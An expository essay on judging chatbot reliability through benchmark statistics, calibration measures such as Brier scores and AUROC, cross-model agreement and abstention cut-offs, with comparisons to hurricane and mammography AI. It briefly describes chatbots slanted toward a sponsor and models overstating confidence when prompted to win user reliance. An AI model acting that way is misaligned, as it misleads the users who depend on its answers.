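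An owner's bias also reaches more people than a dentist's. A patient who doubts one dentist can visit another, but everyone who uses a chatbot set to favour a sponsor gets the same slant. But the chatbot's bias is easier to detect from outside, because testers could ask it 1,000 questions themselves, while the same test of a dentist would take 1,000 patients. If they asked about two equivalent painkillers and the chatbot recommended the sponsor's brand 60% of the time, the result would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

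Disclosure might help too. In another part of his experiment, Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to a language model. A majority did, and more did when they could choose its objective. The most popular choices were the joint payoff and the seller's own payoff. When buyers could see which objective each seller had chosen, sellers whose objective took the buyer into account won most of the business, and the market became more efficient than one with only people. When buyers couldn't see the objective, the improvement disappeared. Erlei's buyers could rely on the displayed objective because the experimenter guaranteed that the model followed it, but a chatbot's users have only the company's word for what its prompt contains and what its training rewarded.

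## How well a measured record predicts the next answer

A user who can't inspect a chatbot's prompt or training can still ask how often its answers have been right. A test score estimates this for one version of a model, at one setting, on questions like those in the test. The score may mislead her because the model was lucky in the test, or because her question isn't much like the tested ones. Statisticians have good methods for dealing with luck, but no formula for deciding whether her question is similar enough to those in the test.

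### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model answers n questions without a mistake. Its error rate may still be above zero, because a model that errs now and then will sometimes get through a run of questions unscathed. If its true error rate is e and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − e)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the error rate is the value of e at which that chance falls to 5%:

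(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n.

If a system answers 50 test questions without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is about 6% at 95% confidence. After 300 error-free answers, the bound is about 1%. A company that wants to claim at most one error in 1,000 needs about 3,000 error-free answers. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the test does not show that.

In the earlier example, the woman with the headache needed a yes to be right about 99.8% of the time, or all but once in 501. To show that a chatbot meets this standard, someone would have to check about 1,500 of its yeses to questions like hers and find no mistake. If one turned out to be wrong, the tester would have to check about 2,400 in total and find no other mistakes.

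A test this strict will also fail many models that are good enough. A model that gives one mistaken yes in 2,000 has about a quarter of the error rate she can accept, yet it would get through 1,500 yeses without a mistake only 47% of the time.

The rule requires independent trials, and testers can easily overcount them. For example, testers might write 3,000 questions by asking about 100 pairs of medicines in 30 different ways each. If a model always gets either all 30 wordings for a pair right or all 30 wrong, the test contains only 100 independent trials. A perfect score then gives an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, not 0.1%. In most real tests, the questions are partly independent.

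Mistakes in the answer key matter too once error rates get this low. If one reference answer in 200 is wrong, a perfect model will appear to err 0.5% of the time. A tester trying to establish a rate of one in 1,000 would have to recheck every apparent mistake by hand.

### Working through AA-Omniscience

On AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test that penalises wrong answers but not refusals, a model's apparent reliability depends heavily on which figure one reads. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Each model answers every question once, without search or other tools. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

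*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes an example question on the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, and the grader should mark 25 as partial and 28.0 as incorrect.

As of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have got about 12% of the questions wrong. It declined the other 9% or answered them only partly.

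The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. For Fable this is 12/21, or about 57%. But of Fable's 91 answers that were either right or wrong, 79 were right, or about 87%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate in the ranking, 4%, at its medium reasoning setting. At its high setting, the rate is 11% and accuracy is 58%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The same article compares Carbon with an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, which also had a rate of 4%. The remaining figures in the table are calculated from the reported ones, with rounding.

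| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Right when it answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 96% |

If Carbon's accuracy at the medium setting is also between 48% and 58%, about 96% or 97% of its answers at that setting are right.

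A hallucination rate describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so Fable's rate of 57% doesn't mean that most of its answers are false. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* made the same point about an older model, which had a rate of 91% but was also the most accurate model that Artificial Analysis had tested. A model that answered every question and got 88% of them right would have a hallucination rate of 100%, although it would give no more wrong answers than Fable does.

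A low rate can also mislead in the other direction. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate in the ranking, at 8%. If a model with this rate knew the answers to only 5 questions in 100, it would get 8% of the other 95 wrong, or about 7.6, so most of the answers it gave would be false.

### Which figure a user needs

The last column of the table shows how often the answers a model gives are right, which is the figure a reader needs once she has an answer. Artificial Analysis doesn't put this figure at the top of its results, but anyone can derive it from the accuracy and the net score. The hallucination rate is more useful to a reader who has reason to think the model won't know, perhaps because the question concerns a tiny company or an unpublished document.

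Someone choosing between models also has to consider the questions they decline. Let a right answer gain her 1 unit, a wrong one lose her x, and a refusal bring nothing. Over 100 questions like those in the test, acting on every answer is worth

- 79 − 12x with Fable,
- 58 − 4.5x with Carbon,
- 48 − 2x with Argon.

Fable is the best choice if x, the harm from a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, is below about 2.8. Carbon is best from there up to 4, and Argon above that. Once x exceeds about 24, she would do better not to act on any of their answers unchecked. The official net score sets x to 1, which suits low-stakes questions better than questions about medicines.

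### What the test measures

Luck in the sample hardly affects these results. With 3,000 questions, the 95% margin of error on Fable's 87% is only about 1.3 percentage points. Jackson and colleagues ran several models through the original test ten times, and the models' net scores barely changed. The margin is much wider for a single topic. If the questions were spread evenly, each topic would have about 71, and an 87% score on one would have a margin of about 8 points either way.

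The larger uncertainty is which questions the 87% applies to. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues wanted them to be answerable only by an expert in the field. They tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to make the test hard enough. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models themselves had not changed.

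Selecting hard questions can lower a model's score a great deal. For example, a model might answer 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly. If a tester then removes 8,000 questions that every model gets right, the remaining 2,000 include all 500 that this model got wrong, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 75%.

Fable is therefore probably right more than 87% of the time on everyday questions. The test can't show how much more, let alone whether Fable reaches 99.8% on common painkillers. It also measures only recall of short facts, such as names, dates and numbers. Much of what people want from an adviser is judgement about which facts matter in their case, and a model could be good at recall but poor at judgement, or the reverse.

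### Versions and settings

A record can go out of date quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an accuracy of 36% and a net score of 4.8. A year later the best score was 67, even though the easy questions had been removed. Anyone still judging chatbots by the 2025 results would be much too pessimistic.

New versions can also be worse at what matters to a particular user. Out of 100 questions, Carbon answers ten more correctly than Argon, but it also gives more than twice as many wrong answers. A firm that chose Argon because it rarely guessed might not want to upgrade to Carbon.

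People may not be using the version that testers examined. *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when Google released Carbon generally in November 2026, it offered the model in its consumer apps to Google AI Ultra subscribers. Those subscriptions start at $99.99 a month in the United States. Someone who read about Carbon's score and then opened the Gemini app without that subscription would have been using a different model.

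Fable's 79% likewise comes from its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average of 44 minutes per task at this setting across the company's wider set of tests, many of which involve long projects. The extra effort made little difference to recall, since Fable's accuracy was still 77% two settings lower. The setting mattered more for Carbon, whose hallucination rate was 4% at medium and 11% at high.

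Fable's tested configuration also includes a fallback, in which a second model takes over when the first refuses a question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, refused many scientific questions because of its safeguards. With the fallback on, it scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and came second. When the testers counted its refusals as failures instead, it scored 56% and came 94th. Both scores are accurate, but the higher one applies to a user whose app has the fallback and the lower one to a programmer who has left it off.

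### Wording, search and leaked questions

Before each question, Jackson and colleagues told the models to answer only if they were confident and said that declining was better than being wrong. Hardly anybody gives a chatbot this instruction. A similar one made the small open models described earlier decline far more often. Without such an instruction, a model may guess on questions that it declined in the test, so its everyday answers could be less reliable than the table suggests.

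The test questions are also unusually clear. An early draft of one asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the question-writing system changed it to ask which Privy Council case had done so in 2020. The system dropped questions it couldn't make precise. Real users ask vague questions like the early draft, and to answer them usefully, the model has to detect that something is missing.

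Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and a test of memory is a poor guide to how well they will do it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports results from Google's FACTS benchmark for three models that have since been replaced:

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with web search |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
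| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two parts of the benchmark use different questions, so searching doesn't fully explain the difference between the columns. But the gap between the best and worst of these models shrinks from 46 points when they answer from memory to 11 when they search. A buyer who ruled out Claude 4.5 Opus because of its memory score would have overestimated its disadvantage in a product that searches.

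Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. If a tenth of the questions have leaked and a model has memorised their answers, it will score 55% even if it knows only half of the material. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private for this reason. It published 600 of the original 6,000, then removed those 600 from version 1.1 and released a new public set.

When version 1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there was no sign that they had been trained on them, but the public set was new and there had been little opportunity for that. The comparison will be more informative when Artificial Analysis repeats it with models trained after October 2026.

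Rankings also differ between subjects. In the 2025 results, Artificial Analysis found that Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first overall and led in law and software engineering, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 led in health and science. Claude's overall rank was therefore not a reason to prefer it for a health question, such as one about blood thinners.

### Answers about the news

Researchers can also test how chatbots do in ordinary use by asking them ordinary questions and having experts mark the replies. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest study of this kind about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

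The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not every problem was a factual error. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and appeared in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%.

Even 20% is hard to compare with a score on AA-Omniscience, because an answer about the news makes many claims and a single serious error is enough for it to be marked down. If an answer contains ten independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong. The risk of error may be fairly low for a reader who needs one fact from the answer, but it is substantial for one who forwards the whole answer to a colleague.

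The study is closer to real use than a recall test, but most of its 3,000 answers were replies to the same 30 questions, so the total overstates the range of questions it tested. The journalists asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which few readers would do. Broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, so they have some interest in the result, although they published their criteria.

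The products have changed since then too. A BBC study from February 2025 found significant problems in 51% of answers, and the BBC's part of the October study showed some improvement. Gemini did worst in October, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. A year later, Gemini models had the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. But a model can decline obscure questions sensibly and still attribute a story to the wrong newspaper, so someone would have to repeat the news study to find out whether Gemini's news answers are now the best.

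### Hurricanes and mammograms

Some AI systems, such as Google DeepMind's hurricane model, have records that are a much better guide to their next answer. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

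The model's task is always to predict where a storm will go and how strong it will be, and within five days everyone can see what the storm did. Every six hours, the center estimates the storm's actual position and measures how far off each forecast was. It does this for every storm, so neither Google nor a critic can choose the cases. Because the result is a distance rather than a simple right or wrong, each forecast gives more information about the model's skill than a quiz question would.

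The record also compares the model with the obvious alternative, the center's own forecasters. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that DeepMind's model had predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts in the 2026 season up to 6 September. Its advantage reached 30% at five days. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

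Even here, the record contains fewer independent trials than it seems to. A dozen storms with 20 forecasts each would produce 240 results, but a model that gets a storm's steering winds wrong on Monday morning will probably get them wrong again that afternoon. A good average also doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a storm that behaves unlike any in the record. The forecasters, who still issue the official forecast, can at least look for signs that a storm is behaving that way.

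With breast cancer, it takes much longer to learn whether a screening result was right. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software scored the risk of cancer, and usually only one radiologist read the image unless the score was high.

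Radiologists using the software found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Calculating these percentages required knowing which cancers screening had missed, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings. A chatbot company usually does no similar follow-up to check whether users who didn't complain got correct answers.

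The women were assigned to each kind of screening at random, so the groups should have been alike in age, health and everything else. That rules out a common problem with records from ordinary use, in which doctors might use the software mainly for easy cases.

Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the group screened with AI, but this difference could well have been due to chance, because the two groups together had fewer than 200 such cancers. Even a large study can leave this kind of uncertainty when the errors that matter most are rare, as mistaken yeses about painkillers would be.

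The trial tested radiologists working with the software, not the software alone. Its result applies most directly to Swedish clinics and the version they used. The women had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, and the full results came out in January 2026. A chatbot company may replace its model several times over a similar period.

A company could still build a record of this kind for a narrow service, such as a chatbot that answers questions about drug interactions. It would keep one version of the chatbot unchanged, draw a random sample of customers' questions, and give the same questions to pharmacists. Other pharmacists would then mark all the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot. If the pharmacists erred on 1% of questions and the chatbot on 0.5%, the test would need about 4,700 answers from the pharmacists as a group and the same number from the chatbot to have an 80%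 chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes an answer, ten pharmacists could finish the marking in about two weeks.

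## Whether a model's stated confidence can be used

A reliability record gives average accuracy, so a user whose chatbot is right 87% of the time still doesn't know whether a particular answer is wrong. If the model also states how sure it is of each answer, she might be able to rely on the answers with high stated confidence and check the rest. That depends on how well its stated confidence tracks its accuracy.

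### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A's stated confidence is 80% for every answer. Model B's is 95% for 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 are right.

Both models are perfectly calibrated, because A is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, and B is right on 95% of those it gives with 95% confidence and 20% of those it gives with 20% confidence. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), is therefore zero for both. To compute it, testers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

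But only B helps a user decide which answers to doubt. Testers measure this ability, called discrimination, with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Model A scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. For B, the right answer has the higher confidence in 76% of comparisons and ties in 23%, so its AUROC is 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875.

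The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. For each answer, it takes the stated probability, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better:

A: 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16

B: 0.8 × (0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95²) + 0.2 × (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.07

The difference affects which answers a user should act on. If a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right one gains, she needs at least 90% confidence to act on an answer. She should ignore all of A's answers, since acting on them would gain 80 units and lose 180. With B, she can act on the 80 answers given at 95% confidence, which would gain 76 units and lose 36.

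A low ECE can therefore be uninformative, as *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of 398 proof problems in theoretical computer science, contains a likely example. At one setting, Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of 2.0%, but the checker accepted only 2.3% of its proofs. A model could get a similarly low error by stating 2% confidence in every proof, which would not help anyone find the few good ones.

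### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Let an answer have a chance p of being right, and let the model state q. The average Brier score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a model that states confidence q when its chance of being right is p has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The stated confidence affects only the second term, which is zero only when q = p. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.21 on average and stating 100% scores 0.30.

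The squaring is essential. If testers averaged the plain gaps instead, a model that is right 70% of the time would score 0.42 by stating 70% and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Lower scores are better, so the model would improve its score by exaggerating.

The Brier score doesn't by itself reward correct answers, however. A model that gave only wrong answers and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect score. Finlay and colleagues therefore kept a separate reward for correct answers when they used a Brier-type reward in training.

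### ConfidenceBench

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that developers couldn't train on them. A quarter involved imagining physical scenes, a quarter were precise calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest asked for details that only someone who had been there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered the questions three times, choosing one of four options and stating the probability that its choice was right.

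Someone who guessed at random and stated 25% confidence each time would have an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The table shows some of the results. The last column, calculated from the accuracy, is the Brier score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy every time, as model A does.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score if confidence never varied |
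|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score. Gemini Pro got more answers right, while Claude's stated confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had given 55% as its confidence in every answer. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right.

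The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. It shows that a person can do about as well as the best of these models on this test, but not how people in general would do.

The mixture of questions also made discrimination easier than it often is in practice. A model can score much better on discrimination just by recognising that it can't know the colour of the kiosk. But a user with 20 questions about medicines needs the model to separate right answers from wrong ones when all the questions look much alike.

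Developers have replaced several of the tested models with newer ones. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, which is newer than any Opus model in the test. Anthropic has also released Sonnet 5, which follows the tested Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI has followed GPT-5 with several versions, including GPT-5.5.

A newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. Flash-Lite was one of the most recent Google models in the test and scored worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that the later GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard version of that test and mildly overconfident in a version that buried the evidence.

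### Hard questions and easy ones

Whether a model looks overconfident depends partly on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, all now old, and found an average confidence of 88% but accuracy of 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and generally underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people.

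In one test, the researchers varied the difficulty without changing the subject. They told models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked them to guess the age at death. The models also stated the chance that their guess was within a given number of years of the actual age, which the researchers compared with the true chance from official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models stated an average chance of 34.2%, when the true chance was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the true chance was 92.0%.

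If a test had 32 of the one-year questions for every 68 of the 20-year ones, these models' average confidence and average accuracy would both be about 66%, and the models would look almost unbiased. Yet they would be far too confident on the hard questions and not confident enough on the easy ones. A user whose questions are harder than the test's should therefore expect more overconfidence than the test found.

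*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a Brier-type reward improved its average calibration but not its AUROC. The model still used only a few high confidence values. Its accuracy fell by 39.1% between an easier mathematics test and a harder one, while its confidence fell by only 9.7%.

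The cause seems to be that a model can't learn from confidence levels it never tries. Before the reward training, Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage that showed the model a wide range of confidence levels. They had it attempt each question 50 times, then set a target for each attempt halfway between the question's success rate and the attempt's own result (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 attempts were right, the target was 80% for the right attempts and 30% for the wrong ones. These targets average 60%, the question's success rate, but still separate right answers from wrong ones. The extra stage improved both calibration and discrimination with five different training methods, with little loss of accuracy.

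### One hundred conjectures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, examines how a frontier model estimates its own chances on unsolved problems. In August 2026 the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. They asked for half to be fairly obscure and half moderately well known. The model estimated its probability of success on each conjecture, then worked on them until 1 September.

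Khaitan and colleagues removed eight problems that had already been solved when the model gave its probabilities, and five that turned out to be badly stated. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which would have meant about 54 solutions.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
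| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's stated chances of success had a Brier score of 0.351, where lower is better. Saying "50%" every time would have scored 0.25, and saying "10%" every time would have scored about 0.09. But the stated chances were useful for ranking problems. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the ones the model rated highest, as long as she read "80%" as something like one in four.

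The evidence for the ranking is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. With only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.52 to 0.91. One argument also settled two of the problems and another settled three, so there were fewer than nine independent successes.

The way the model chose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse. A model could consider 1,000 problems, each with a 10% chance of success, and mistakenly rate 100 of them at 60% and the rest at about 4.4%. Its average confidence would be correct, but it would list only the 100 problems it had overrated and solve about ten of them. Similarly, if a chatbot's confidence contains random error, a user who asks for the three claims it is surest of will tend to get ones it has overrated.

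The model also gave these estimates before it started work. Finlay and colleagues point out that confidence stated before reasoning should match the share of attempts that succeed, while confidence stated afterward should depend on how that particular attempt went. They trained models to state both. For their smaller model, this cut ECE on a mathematics test by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single estimate. So the conjecture study is good evidence about whether a model can predict which problems it will solve, but weaker evidence about whether it can tell a sound finished answer from a faulty one.

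### Agreement as a sign of confidence

A user can also ask the same question several times instead of relying on the model's stated confidence. If the answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. If they all agree, the answer may be correct, or the model may have learned a mistake that it repeats each time.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three older OpenAI models to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question in each run. How consistently a model gave the same answer was only weakly related to whether that answer was right. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, was less consistent and slightly more accurate. Some of the questions may have faulty answer keys, which would exaggerate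 the error rates.

Part of the agreement between the two models was unrelated to science. In a smaller check, both tended to avoid option D, whatever answer the researcher put there. A user who repeats a multiple-choice question should therefore at least shuffle the options.

Asking a different company's model avoids only some of these problems. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 of the science questions. Both were wrong on 14, and on 10 of those they chose the same option, about twice as often as their general tendencies to pick certain letters would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

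Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models share errors. If two models are each right on 80 of 100 four-option questions, err independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, they will agree on about 65 questions and be right on 64 of those, or 98%. If instead both are wrong on the same 12 questions and choose the same wrong option on 70% of those, they will agree on about 80 questions and be right on 72, or 90%.

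Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. In the second case, the models disagree on about 20 questions, and each is right on only about eight of them (41%). *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) supports this use. On a broad test of knowledge, the 20% of answers rated safest based on a second model's reaction were nearly all right.

Adding more models doesn't remove the shared errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, 17 of which every model got wrong, so a vote among their answers could be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. An estimate based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted less than half as many of these shared failures, so testers have to count them directly. Seventeen is a small number, but Chen found that the estimates were similarly low for programming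 tasks. A single strong model usually did about as well as any combination.

### When to decline

Developers can use any of these signals to make a system decline questions when its confidence is below a cut-off. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline, given how bad an error is compared with declining. Raising the cut-off lowers coverage, the share of questions answered, and should make the remaining answers more accurate.

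The table shows how this works for a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated model answering 1,000 questions. It is 99% sure of 400 answers, 90% sure of 300, 70% sure of 200 and 40% sure of 100. The last column is based on the user gaining 1 unit from each right answer and losing 4 from each wrong one.

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of answers given | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
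| 40% | 100% | 846 | 154 | 84.6% | 230 |
| 70% | 90% | 806 | 94 | 89.6% | 430 |
| 90% | 70% | 666 | 34 | 95.1% | 530 |
| 99% | 40% | 396 | 4 | 99.0% | 380 |

With these stakes, an answer is worth acting on if it has more than an 80% chance of being right, so the best policy is for the model to answer when its stated confidence is 90% or 99% and decline otherwise. Answering only at 99% would avoid 30 more errors but lose 270 right answers.

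The cut-off works only if the stated confidence is accurate. The model in the conjecture study was right on 24% of the problems where it stated at least 75% confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives a simple check that doesn't assume calibration. A policy for when to answer beats declining every question only if the accuracy of the answers given exceeds the user's threshold.

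A confidence signal that better separates right answers from wrong ones lets a system answer more questions at the same error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two signals for a small model, Qwen-7B, on school science questions. If at most 10% of its answers could be wrong, the model could answer 0.9% of questions using the average probability of the words in an answer, and 46.3% using its own check of the answer. The improvement was much smaller on a test about common misconceptions, where a model may make the same mistake when it checks an answer as when it gave it.

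Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Users might prefer the newer version for leads they will check and the older one for answers they will act on directly.

### What a calibrated "90%" leaves out

Calibration, like average accuracy, describes a whole set of questions. If a chatbot states 90% confidence in its answers about medicines, that figure can be right overall but too low for common drugs and too high for rare ones. A patient who takes a rare drug can learn this only if someone has tested the chatbot separately on rare drugs.

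Good calibration on average doesn't make a model's probabilities consistent with each other. The claim that a drug was approved before 1990, for example, can't be less likely than the claim that it was approved in 1987. *Rethinking LLM Confidence* found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time, even when they seemed well calibrated.

Calibration can also fail when the kind of question changes. GPT-5 at its standard setting had an ECE of 0.067 on ConfidenceBench. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) tested five models on 300 future events that people were betting on, and only one did better than stating how often such events happen. GPT-5.2, one of the five, had an ECE of 0.395 at a very high reasoning setting. The model version and reasoning setting also differed, so the change of subject may not explain the whole difference.

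Whether a model's stated confidence can be used may also depend on the form of the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues found that the best of 15 models got 90.5% of multiple-choice questions right. When the models had to write their answers, none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness. A model that learned how sure to be from multiple-choice tests could be badly overconfident when a client asks for written advice.

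If only the level of confidence is wrong, testers can correct it by checking a sample of answers from the new domain to see how often those given with "90%" confidence are right. Agreement among repeated answers may also help. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used it to adjust confidence on mathematics problems, and this still helped when the language changed. Average ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw token probabilities. But the method's statistical guarantee no longer applied, because it depends on new questions resembling the old ones.

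No such correction works if the model can't rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. On very hard biomedical questions, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) found AUROCs of about 0.5, meaning that answers given with higher confidence were no more likely to be right. A tester could still lower every confidence to match the average accuracy, but as with model A, the confidences wouldn't show which answers were more likely to be right.

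The woman with the headache needs a yes that is right about 99.8% of the time, which is hard to establish from stated confidence. Michael and colleagues found that the models not designed for step-by-step reasoning stated a multiple of five in 91.4% of their reports, and a model that always does so can't report a figure between 95% and 100%. Even if her model stated 99.8%, showing that the figure was accurate would take about 1,500 correct yeses, as before, all given at that confidence. The record would also have to come from ordinary use, since a model may overstate its confidence when its prompt rewards it for getting the user to rely on it.

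## What can be checked, and at what cost

When neither a model's record nor its stated confidence is enough, a user can check the answer directly. By the earlier formula, a check is worth making if it catches enough serious errors to justify the effort and expense. Checking a proof by machine requires the least trust, followed by running code against tests, looking up a cited source, and asking an expert or another model to review the answer.

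### Machine-checked proof

No mathematician can personally verify every result she uses, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, lets a computer do much of that checking. People or models write a theorem and its proof as code. Lean turns the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and theorems already proved. Other parts of Lean help to find proofs, but according to Lean's manual, bugs in those parts don't threaten the result, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

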